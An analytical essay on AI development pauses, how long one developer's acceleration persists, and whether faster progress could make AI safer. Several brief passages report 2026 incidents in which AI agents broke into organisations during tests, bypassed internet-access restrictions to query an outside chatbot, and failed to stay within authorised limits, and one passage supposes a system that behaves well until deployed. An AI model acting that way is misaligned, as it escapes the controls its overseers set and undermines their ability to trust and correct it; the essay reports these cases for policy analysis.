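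Kokotajlo differs from Bostrom mainly on how long the late period has to be. He thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, and the plan allows the pause to continue until it is solved. Overall, he expects that people will not solve it in time. If he is right about the difficulty, the burst of progress at the start of a pause leaves most of the danger in place, and the fifth year of the pause could be worth as much as the first.

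AI 2040 also spreads out the social changes. Axios reports that it is meant to soften massive job losses and give governments more time to make policy. A short pause after AGI exists would help less with both, because many of the changes would come from systems already in use.

### How much delay does concern produce?

In December 2022, Christiano guessed that developers would delay by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle. In the median scenario among those that go badly, he expected a delay of one to two years. He thought longer delays would be hard for institutional, political and social reasons.

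Events in 2026 give a first indication of the answer. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, also stopped some of its work.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
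| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, with no end date |

OpenAI describes the August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Much of the time seems to have gone into containment. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI had already paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run.

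The September stop was broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training had got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

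The August pauses were much shorter than Christiano's lowest guess. They delayed advanced AI by less than their own length, if at all, because each company stopped only part of its work and others carried on. At Bostrom's Phase 1 rate, a two-week delay to the whole field would have lowered a 20% risk by about 0.04 percentage points. The same delay at the start of Phase 2 would lower risk by about 0.7 points.

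Developers have shown that they will stop training when their own systems cause visible incidents. Such incidents may become more common as AI becomes more capable, so the longer pauses that Christiano had in mind could still happen. But a system that behaves well until it is deployed would give developers no such reason to stop.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a longer and more deliberate delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he argues for "an extra year or two". He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

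Outside evaluators can make a pause more useful, but they do not create extra time. None of the dated commitments under the White House accord sets a slower pace of development either.

The value of Amodei's extra time would depend on when it came. In Bostrom's five-year scenario, adding one year before AGI exists lowers the risk at launch from 15.5% to 14.7%, and adding two lowers it to 14.0%. Waiting a year between building AGI and launching it lowers the risk to 8.8%, and waiting two years lowers it to 7.8%. The second year of waiting lowers the risk by only one percentage point because the burst is over by then.

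### Late months depend on early ones

The case for saving all delay for the end leaves out the preparation that a late pause needs. In Bostrom's model, progress in Phase 2 is equally fast however people spend Phase 1. In practice, researchers who enter the field on the first day of a 3.6-month pause would spend much of it learning.

Some preparation can't fit into the pause. Tests that take an evaluator six months to build won't be ready in time unless the work starts beforehand. Secure facilities for studying a dangerous system and laws that let officials suspend its release also need work beforehand. Without such a law, the company that built the system decides whether to pause at the moment when it has the most to gain from a launch.

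In a modified version of Bostrom's scenario, the developer has only a 50% chance of pausing for 1.3 years and otherwise launches immediately, which makes the average risk at launch about 11.8%. An extra year of Phase 1 lowers that risk by 0.6 percentage points through ordinary safety research. If the extra year also makes progress during the pause 10% faster and raises the chance of a pause to 60%, it lowers the risk by about 1.6 points in total, roughly as much as the first month of the pause itself.

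## Does one developer's acceleration last until advanced AI arrives?

Suppose a chatbot release puts AI progress four weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been. By the time advanced AI arrives, the field could still be four weeks ahead, or it could be one week or ten weeks ahead. Persistence, the remaining lead divided by the initial lead, would be 1, 0.25 or 2.5, respectively.

It would be 0.25, for example, if the shift halved every two years and advanced AI arrived after four. In general, if a shift S halves every h years, the part that remains after T years is

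remaining shift = S · 2^(−T/h)

| Advanced AI arrives after | Weeks left of a 4-week shift that halves every year | Every 2 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 2 years | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 years | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 8 years | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.3 |

A shift that fades matters more when advanced AI is near, because it has less time to fade. But nobody has measured how quickly such shifts fade, and some may grow instead, depending on what the release changed.

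| What the release changes | What happens to the shift |
|---|---|
| The date of a discovery that others would soon have made | Shrinks to the others' delay, or to less |
| The date of investment that would have come anyway | Shrinks as chips, power or skilled people run short |
| The growth rate of investment, permanently | Grows |
| Which companies compete | Probably grows, and developers may also become less careful |

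### Discoveries that others would soon have made

Suppose a developer finds a new training method six weeks before a rival would have found it. If every later advance builds on this method, each one, including advanced AI, arrives six weeks sooner. If the method only makes models better by a fixed amount, the speedup disappears on the day the rival would have found it. The discovery can therefore bring advanced AI forward by at most six weeks, unless it also changes something else, such as funding.

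A tool that makes AI research 10% faster falls in between. If a developer releases it six months before a rival would have released a similar one, the field does 6.6 months' work in those six months. After that, the rival's tool would have made research 10% faster anyway, so the early release leaves the field about 18 days ahead but doesn't permanently increase its speed.

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* draws this distinction for human progress as a whole. An advancement moves the future earlier by a fixed amount of time. A speed-up makes progress permanently faster, so the amount of time gained keeps growing. If progress were 1% faster, the world would achieve in 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101. Ord suspects that most possible speed-ups would happen eventually anyway, in which case causing one now only produces an advancement. For example, people invented agriculture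 independently in at least five parts of the world. The phonetic alphabet may be an exception, since it appeared only once.

Ord also thinks that advancing all progress by a year might take about as much work as everyone alive does in a year, so he expects realistic efforts to advance it by something closer to days. A single company can speed up AI by more than that because the field is much smaller, but Ord's estimate is still a reason to doubt any claim that one product brought advanced AI forward by a year.

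### Investment brought forward

Extra money speeds up AI research by buying chips, electricity and skilled work, all of which can run short. Christiano gives an example in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). If AI companies buy every available graphics processor today, they can train bigger models next year. For the next increase, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has to make more chips, which takes longer. The increase after that requires new factories, which take longer still.

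Without the boom, companies would have run into the same shortage somewhat later. Once the same factories limit progress in both cases, most of the lead is gone, except for what researchers learned from the extra chips in the meantime.

Ord similarly argues in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that a short burst of faster progress can leave a lasting lead if everything moves forward together. If only some fields move forward, the others may hold them back. An investment boom can double an AI company's budget within a year, but it can't double the electricity grid or the number of experienced chip engineers that quickly.

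But supply also responds to demand. Demand from data centres has already prompted attempts to build and restart nuclear power plants. If a boom leads to a chip factory that nobody would otherwise have built, it may still be adding to the chip supply when advanced AI is close. The same release can therefore cause both a shift that fades and one that grows.

### Faster growth and new competitors

Suppose investment in AI grows by 40% a year and advanced AI arrives when investment reaches ten times its present level, which takes 6.8 years. If a release permanently raises the growth rate to 42%, advanced AI arrives in about 6.6 years instead. Investment is about two weeks ahead of its old schedule after the first year, and 14 weeks ahead by the time advanced AI arrives.

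If the growth rate is 42% for one year and then returns to 40%, investment stays about two weeks ahead. The first year's figures would look the same if growth stayed at 42%, so we can't tell from early data on a boom whether the faster growth will last.

A release can also draw companies into AI development that then stay in the field. Each new competitor adds research every year, which would tend to make the acceleration grow. A new competitor can also lead the leading developer to cut short a pause, which adds risk even if advanced AI arrives on the same date.

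### How much did ChatGPT bring forward?

The most detailed public attempt to estimate the effect of one release is an exchange from early 2023 between Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method OpenAI used for ChatGPT that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Habryka thought this work had sped up AI considerably.

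He guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, mainly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this unreasonable at first. He thought ChatGPT had such an effect because people hadn't realised how good language models already were, and that they would have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

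Habryka then explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. About $100 billion of this went to new companies and the rest to organisations like Google and Microsoft. He thought investment varied by around 50% from year to year, and that products explained about half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that, which he found plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

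The $10 billion raised that total by only 2% to 5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. They still disagreed about how much sooner the money would bring advanced AI.

| Who | What the estimate assumes | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Investment rises by 2% to 5% for one year | Less than 1 week |
| Christiano | Total investment rises by 2% to 5% | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Christiano | All effects of releasing ChatGPT, compared with no release | 1 to 4 weeks |
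| Habryka | The money aims more directly at AGI, and the release may have changed the race | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka thought each of these dollars would shorten the wait for AGI three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment, though he said he was hugely uncertain about this multiplier. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate seems to come from a small chance that ChatGPT changed the race between companies far more than the money alone would suggest.

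We can check the estimate of one to two weeks with simple arithmetic. If investment doubles every year, a lasting 2% rise puts investment about a week and a half ahead of schedule, and a 5% rise puts it 3.7 weeks ahead. Christiano's figure is somewhat lower, which makes sense if progress also depends on things money can't quickly buy, such as experienced researchers.

The estimate depends on total investment as much as on the $10 billion. One commenter thought the major companies could hardly spend more than about $50 billion on AI in 2023. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies brings the total to $150 billion. The $10 billion is nearly 7% of that, which by the same arithmetic would put investment almost five weeks ahead.

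Christiano's point about GPT-4 would make the effect much smaller. GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have attracted the same extra $10 billion a year without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT added only 15 weeks' worth, or about $2.9 billion. Christiano estimated that a full year of the increase would speed up AI by less than a week, so 15 weeks of it would speed up AI by at most two days, or ten days with Habryka's highest multiplier. Christiano's overall estimate was still one to four weeks because he thought ChatGPT also sped up AI in other ways.

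They also disagreed about how soon another company would have used RLHF. Habryka pointed out that the only other leading lab to have set it up was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano was confident that the people who built ChatGPT would have used it, or something equally good, without his work. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing that often behaved badly. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was not commercially viable. A commenter replied that it was poorly trained even by the standards of the older method, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models did not. The Bing case can't settle how replaceable RLHF was, because the claim that Microsoft trained the chatbot without it was a guess.

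Both men were more worried about new competitors than about the weeks of acceleration. Habryka expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the companies then in the lead, and thought regulation would be harder to pass once both were investing heavily. Another commenter replied that large companies often support rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. The commenter's examples included carmakers and taxi companies that lobbied against newcomers, but these are weak evidence about Google and Microsoft, which were developing the new technology themselves.

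Both estimates measure how much sooner AGI arrives, so they already account for any acceleration that fades before then. Halving Christiano's four-week estimate because shifts fade would count the fading twice.

### Does early progress slow later progress?

Christiano expects shifts to shrink mainly because of overhang, a gap between what available chips and methods allow and what people have built. If developers neglect an easy improvement, the gap grows until somebody notices and closes it quickly. Making the improvement early speeds up progress now but leaves less to gain later.

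Increasing spending early also leaves less room to increase it later. In 2023, a company could still easily spend ten times as much on a training run, because runs were cheap compared with what large companies could afford. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* describes a hypothetical in which humanity trained a model like GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million, using many more of the slower computers of the time. Further progress would then have been harder, because further increases in spending would soon have become too expensive.

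Christiano guesses that if improvements to AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in many steps) speed up progress by one day now, the world gets half of that day back later, a persistence of 0.5. He is sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days returned, so persistence could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.

If chips, software, investment and training of researchers all moved forward by a day, advanced AI would arrive exactly a day sooner. So if some of these inputs have a persistence below 1, others must have a persistence above 1. Christiano puts software and investment in AI below 1, and better or more plentiful chips well above it. If he is right, the effect of a chatbot release that mostly funds software research would shrink over time, while the effect of one that mostly funds chip factories could grow.

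The world gets the half day back later, when AI systems are very powerful. Christiano thinks a day of safety work is probably worth at least twice as much then. On these figures, losing a day of safety work now and gaining half a day later roughly cancel out, although advanced AI still arrives half a day sooner. He still calls raising investment harmful, but much less so than people might expect.

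He acknowledges that others believe early progress builds momentum that speeds up later progress. He thinks both theory and the ten years of AI progress before 2023 count against this, but he doesn't give the evidence.

### Conjecture's reply

The AI safety company Conjecture replied to Christiano's post on RLHF within weeks. Its reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), argues that people should not assume others would soon have made the same discovery. Few researchers worked at the leading edge of AI, and they faced little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so even an obvious idea could go unused for years.

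Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. According to Conjecture, a small group of hobbyists knew about it for a few years before AI companies began training models to do it, and this delay greatly slowed progress. But according to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, several people found the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it even earlier. On this account, it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and because the technique did not yet work very well. If that is right, publicising it sooner would have made little difference.

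Conjecture also argues that small early steps compound. If AI capability grows exponentially, a slightly higher starting point leads to a much larger difference later. This is true of capability but not of time. In the LessWrong discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, one commenter writes exponential progress as

dC/dt = kC

where C is capability and k is a constant. A discovery that raises C moves the field to a later point on the same curve. The time saved is however long the rest of the field would have needed to get there, and compounding does not add to it.

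The commenter was responding to Conjecture's dollar example. If a discovery brings in $2 billion of investment that grows by 20% a year, the sum reaches $12.4 billion after ten years. But if the whole field starts with $200 billion and grows at the same rate, it reaches about $1,240 billion. The discovery adds 1% to investment at both the start and the end, which puts investment just under three weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been at each point.

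The same holds whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached, even if progress keeps getting faster. The field passes through the same stages a fixed time earlier, so persistence is exactly 1. The shift grows only if the release changes the growth process itself, for example by persuading investors to raise their spending faster every year. It shrinks if progress partly depends on things that happen on a fixed schedule, such as a chip factory that will open in 2028 regardless.

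Compounding therefore doesn't fix the problem with Conjecture's argument, but the argument still counts against Christiano's estimate, because even a persistence of 1 is twice his best guess.

Conjecture's objection to the overhang argument is stronger. Closing an overhang makes AI more capable now, so it speeds up AI. A commenter in the same discussion describes the extreme case in which this would do no harm. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive in ten years, and somebody can make five years of progress happen at once, followed by five years with none. AGI would still arrive in ten years, so persistence would be zero. This requires that others are nearly certain to close the gap anyway, and that closing it early doesn't attract money or lead to further discoveries. ChatGPT clearly failed the second condition because it attracted a great deal of money.

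Conjecture adds that many small accelerations add up. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 might have brought powerful AI a few days closer, and that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most. If 100 people each brought it three days closer, the total would be about ten months. This sum is probably too high because their contributions overlap. If a company needed both of its founders, crediting each of them with the whole company counts it twice.

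### Catch-up growth in other technologies

If overhangs make speed-ups and delays shrink over time, a technology that people held back for a while should later grow unusually fast until it returns to its old trend. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for such cases and found none. A follow-up comment on the LessWrong version gives land speed records as a partial exception. They showed some catch-up, but it did not last, and few people were trying to break them.

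This is evidence against a persistence far below 1. If catch-up growth rarely followed delays in other technologies, those delays lasted, and we should expect accelerations to last too. The evidence is weaker for AI because chips would keep improving while AI development paused, and few other technologies have an input that gets so much better and cheaper even when they aren't using it. The search also looked at long interruptions, and a shift of a few weeks would be too small to see in most historical records.

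### How quickly do rivals catch up?

Competition has become much closer since Conjecture wrote that almost no developers were at the leading edge. A developer that takes the lead in capability now keeps it for a median of about seven weeks. The best open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones.

These gaps support Christiano's view that one company's discoveries are now easy to replace. In the earlier example, if a rival would have released the research tool after seven weeks instead of six months, the early release would leave the field only four or five days ahead. But a median doesn't show exceptions, and an unusually original discovery might stay ahead for much longer.

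We can't tell from the gaps how long the rival would have taken if the leader had done nothing. Once a company releases a model, its competitors know what is possible, can study the model's answers and can raise money to match it. Without the release, the rival might have needed a year. Or it may already have had a finished model and been waiting for a good moment to launch, in which case seven weeks is an overestimate of the time it needed.

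A short lead also doesn't show whether the whole field is further along than it would otherwise have been. If ChatGPT made every company progress 10% faster, they could be just as close together as before, so even a complete record of who led and for how long would not show the speedup.

The same gap limits how much a single company can delay AI. If the leader is seven weeks ahead and pauses for ten, a rival overtakes it after seven, and the world's most capable model arrives at most seven weeks late.

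### Spending and supply since 2023

Spending has not slowed, as we might expect it would have by now if ChatGPT had only brought forward money that was about to run out. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, a rise of 77% (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Most of the recent growth is for AI, although the totals also include warehouses and other ordinary investments. These four companies alone plan to spend more than Habryka's highest guess for all AI investment in 2023.

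This fits the view that early success builds momentum, but it also fits the view that ChatGPT made no lasting difference. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 might have started the same boom 15 weeks later, and spending in 2026 would look almost the same. To tell which view is right, we would need to know how fast spending would have grown without ChatGPT, which we can't observe. Christiano's argument predicts that at some point before advanced AI arrives, growth will be slower than it would have been if the boom had started later. That doesn't require an absolute slowdown by 2026.

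The same growth makes any new shock smaller relative to the total. In 2023, $10 billion was 2% to 5% of Habryka's total. In 2026, it is 1.4% of the four companies' planned spending, and at their current growth rate it moves spending ahead by about nine days. A release would need to attract far more money than ChatGPT did to have the same effect.

Supply also doesn't always seem to keep up with demand. Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, while the company had planned computing capacity for growth of ten times a year, according to Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026). When demand exceeds capacity by that much, another popular product may mainly change which company gets the chips. If Anthropic outbids a competitor for a data centre, its progress speeds up while the competitor's slows, and the field as a whole may gain little.

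Spending can't grow by 77% a year for long, because at that rate the four companies would be spending about $4 trillion in 2029. If money, chips or electricity limit growth several years before advanced AI arrives, most of the investment that any one release brought forward will have stopped mattering by then. If advanced AI arrives first, the acceleration will have had little time to shrink.

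## Could faster development make AI itself safer?

If part of an acceleration lasts, safety researchers and governments have less time before advanced AI arrives. Some people think AI could still be safer if it arrived sooner, because a slower route has its own dangers. They usually argue this when objecting to a pause. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a moratorium would weaken alignment research, make later progress more abrupt and shift AI development to less careful developers. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, tentatively favours slowing down, but she lists several ways in which speed might help, which she thinks "could basically all go either way".

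### Do chips and methods pile up during a delay?

If governments stopped companies from training larger models while chips kept improving, companies could suddenly train much larger models once the ban ended. Belrose thinks nearly all the risk from misalignment comes from jumps like this, because researchers would have little time to study each new system or to use well-tested AI to align the next one. She also expects researchers to learn little during the ban. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to test their ideas on, and she thinks most of their theories turned out to be useless.

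AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a jump. First, the limit must end suddenly or companies must evade it. Second, companies must then be able to catch up with where they would have been without it. They are unlikely to catch up fully, because a training run goes better if the company has already done one a tenth of the size.

Estimates of how much could build up during a pause vary enormously. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy 2.3 times as much after a three-year pause. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimates a 32,000-fold increase by multiplying 64 for better chips, 64 for better methods and 8 for higher spending. The post itself argues that a pause would also reduce investment in chips, research and staff, so all three would grow more slowly.

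That reply is weaker if companies keep buying chips to run the models they already have. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, April 2026) reported that leading AI companies feared they had secured too little computing power. In such a market, a ban on larger training runs would leave few chips idle, but when the ban ended, companies could switch some chips from serving customers to training.

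We can estimate the effect of a pause with the equations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which cover the same final 18 months of development as Gan's earlier papers. In this model, the stock of chips doubles every six months, including during the pause. After a 12-month pause at the start, developers have four times as many chips and work twice as fast, so they finish in 11.2 months instead of 18. The pause therefore delays the end by only 5.2 months.

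| What happens during the 12-month pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Chip growth stops, safety research continues | 40% |
| Chip growth continues, safety research continues | 52% |
| Chip growth stops, safety research achieves nothing | 76% |
| Chip growth continues, safety research achieves nothing | 87% |

Gan takes the 75% and 40% targets from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and derives the other figures from the equations. Continued chip growth removes about a third of the pause's benefit. It makes the pause harmful only if safety research runs at less than about 37% of its normal rate during the pause. Belrose's case therefore depends on both of her claims, that chips pile up and that researchers learn little while they wait.

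Her second claim was more plausible in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4 to study. The models of 2026 can work on their own for hours and have broken out of test environments, so researchers would have plenty to study during a one-year pause. They might still run out of useful experiments during a ten-year pause.

In Gan's equations, a given gain in capability is equally risky at any speed, so they leave out any extra danger from the jump itself. At the end of the stretch, progress is about 35% faster than it would have been without the pause, but the additional research has made each gain 36% less dangerous. The extra speed would cancel that reduction only if it made each gain over 57% more dangerous. Someone who thinks humanity has only one chance to align a superintelligence could believe that it does, but nobody has measured the effect.

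Developers could also use the extra chips for safety instead of speed. Gan shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that after a one-year pause, a developer could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. But without an agreement or a rule about how to restart, a rival might use all of its chips to get ahead.

There is little historical evidence of such jumps. AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none, though a later comment on its post suggests that navies between the world wars were a partial exception. Tonnage figures seem to show catch-up growth for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers' navies.

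### Would less careful developers take the lead?

A campaign to slow AI may have the most influence on developers who already worry about safety. Grace cites the writer Scott Alexander's concern that the United States and the more careful companies would slow down while others overtook them. Belrose adds that the least cautious researchers would move to companies in countries without a pause, or work for them remotely.

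This justifies speeding up only if today's leaders are more careful than their rivals and speed helps them stay ahead. If the whole field moves forward by a month, the same companies will lead when advanced AI arrives. If one company's release draws in new competitors, the careful developers may end up with a smaller lead.

The evidence that today's leading AI companies are careful is mixed. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both support pacing frontier AI development, and their companies disclosed break-ins by their agents and stopped some training. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. So a careful company may act much like a careless one when its competitors are close.

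The closest followers of the leading American AI companies include Chinese companies whose models anyone can download. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* that Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 on an index of general ability, ahead of two other Chinese open models. Anthropic's best model scored 58 on the same index that month. If American companies paused for long enough, developers like Xiaomi could take the lead with models whose safeguards users can remove.

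A leader can pause for longer than its lead suggests, however, because followers progress partly by copying its discoveries. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of discoveries to copy and takes 12 months to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader takes only 4.4 months. Copying also limits what the leader gains by racing, since its new discoveries speed up the follower too.

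Gan finds that a national monthly limit on risk lowers the leading country's own probability of causing a catastrophe but raises the global probability. The limit slows the leader mostly late in development, when the follower has very capable systems and can catch up. Reserving a fixed share of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly. Governments could also extend the lead without anyone speeding up, by restricting the follower's research or its access to the leader's discoveries.

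Racing may be the wrong response even to a reckless rival. In a simple model by Grace, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends everything on capabilities. A developer who works only on safety is certain to lose the race, but the rival gets half the benefit of that work. This is still the developer's best choice in this example, because winning without safety is worse than losing to a rival whose AI is half as safe as it could be. Grace doesn't trust the exact numbers, but the example shows that a less careful rival is not automatically a reason to hurry.

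### Is it easier to coordinate now than later?

If advanced AI came sooner, fewer developers would have to agree on how to handle it. Few companies can build the most capable models today, and Grace guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown. As chips get cheaper and knowledge spreads, more companies may reach the same level, and an agreement would then have to include more of them.

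The argument holds if new developers join mainly because time passes. But if they join because AI has become impressive and profitable, faster progress brings them in sooner. ChatGPT's effect on Google and Microsoft is an example. By September 2026, six American technology companies had to sign the White House accord, and it didn't cover Xiaomi or any other Chinese developer. It already seems too late for two or three companies to settle the matter between themselves.

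Coordination also depends on whether governments want it, which can change within months. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is far from an agreement to slow down, and Trump vowed a few days later never to "stifle" AI. But the announcement supports Grace's point that each extra year is another chance for public opinion and relations between countries to improve.

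Whether two rivals need to coordinate at all depends on how dangerous they think AI is. In Grace's version of the race, building AI costs 1 unit, and a player who builds it alone takes 10 units from the other. If building destroys everything with probability p, both lose 10 units, and any builder has still paid the cost. The expected payoffs to one player are

| | Other player builds | Other player waits |
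|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
| Wait | −10 | 0 |

Building is better whatever the other country does if p is below 45%, and waiting is always better if p is above 90%. Between those values, each country wants to do the same as the other, so better communication could be enough to stop the race. Grace works through the case of 50% and stresses that the payoffs are invented. If the payoffs were right, evidence that raised both countries' estimates of p from 30% to 60% would make an agreement much easier, and some of that evidence may take time to collect.

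Gan gives a better reason to negotiate soon. During a pause, the growing stock of chips would let a country that cheated catch up or pull ahead more quickly, leaving the other country less time to respond. In one example, voluntary cooperation works for 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it works for 31.8 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, it never works. Countries at similar levels need more monitoring, so an agreement may become harder as China catches up. But governments can reach an agreement earlier without building advanced AI earlier.

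### Does society learn by living with weaker AI?

People who use AI every day may notice its faults and regulate it more sensibly than people who only read about it. If companies hold back their systems, the public may underestimate what AI can do and later trust a system much more powerful than expected. Grace lists this among the possible benefits of speed, and Bostrom includes the lost chance to adapt to weaker systems among the ways a pause can fail.

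An early release gives people more experience only if it lengthens the time between the weaker system and advanced AI. Suppose a company releases a chatbot four weeks sooner. If advanced AI also arrives four weeks sooner, people get no extra time with the chatbot beforehand. If half of the speedup fades and advanced AI arrives only two weeks sooner, people gain two weeks of experience but lose two weeks of preparation. That would be worthwhile only if society benefited more from a week of using the chatbot than from a week of preparation by governments and researchers.

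Some learning depends on having capable systems. The attack on Hugging Face led to the White House accord, which theoretical arguments had not achieved. But the attack happened during an evaluation, so developers could have learned much the same lesson without releasing anything to the public, if they tested their models and disclosed the results.

Wide release is more useful for finding out how AI changes jobs, politics and personal relationships. *Cruxes for overhang* similarly says that safety researchers need access to powerful models, while most of society's adaptation seems to require people to use them. A company can give researchers a model months before selling it.

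### Could a badly designed pause make AI more dangerous?

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm. A pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause when it matters. A ban with an exemption for national security could move AI from companies to the military, which would put more emphasis on destructive uses and allow less public oversight. Some countries might sign an agreement and then cheat. Strict enforcement could require a surveillance system that remains after it is no longer needed, and a temporary ban might never end.

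In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose expects a realistic pause to leave out some countries. Illegal laboratories could rent chips abroad, and legal companies could look for loopholes in the definition of a forbidden model. Safety researchers might need official permission for experiments, which would slow their work. Belrose also opposes a global pause, because the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. In the discussion of the essay, a critic suggested a temporary pause to give countries time to build stronger international regulation. Belrose replied that a temporary pause would not necessarily lead to such regulation.

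How likely these harms are depends on whether determined developers would keep working in secret or in other countries. Grace's examples suggest that restraint often spreads without a treaty. Almost nobody tries to clone or genetically modify humans, although a country might gain from it. American regulators stopped human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades, even though the disease kills roughly 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also doubts that regulators need to understand AI to slow it down, since clumsy rules slow many industries by accident. But such rules may also slow safety research, and AI has far more military value than a vaccine.

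Events in 2026 don't test the argument directly, because no government imposed a pause on advanced AI. Developers stopped some work voluntarily and publicly, which avoids most of the dangers on Bostrom's list but may not avoid secrecy. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept a more capable model inside the company, where outsiders could learn less about it. A ban on releases that allowed training to continue would have the same effect across the industry.

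Bostrom thinks a pause by the leader alone is less likely than a government ban to cause many of these problems. A national moratorium can last longer but brings a greater risk of bureaucracy and military control. An international ban with good inspections could prevent a military race, though it is more likely to become permanent. He also describes a smaller agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

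All these dangers come from how a government or company delays AI. A pause that drives work into secret programmes may leave the world worse off even though advanced AI arrives later, but that doesn't mean earlier arrival would have been safer.

### Undoing an acceleration and imposing a delay

The world can gain the same year in several ways, and it will be in a different position at the end of each.

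| Source of the extra year | Chips at the end of the year | Likely effect on who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers produce fewer chips | Fewer than otherwise | Developers who use chips most efficiently gain |
| Governments ban larger training runs | Nearly as many as otherwise | Companies below the limit catch up, and countries outside the ban may overtake |
| The leading developer pauses | As many as otherwise | Rivals catch up |
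| A company does not make a release that would have sped up the field | Somewhat fewer than after the release | The order stays about the same, perhaps with fewer competitors |

Slower chip production leaves no stock of unused chips, and AI Impacts excludes more expensive computing power from the cases where overhang matters. But a commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that a chip shortage would make developers work harder on efficiency, and that some of the resulting methods might also improve much larger models once chips became plentiful.

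Belrose's argument best fits a ban on larger training runs, because chips pile up during the ban and it may end on a single day. Governments could reduce the resulting jump in training size by raising the limit gradually, but Belrose doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule while other countries caught up.

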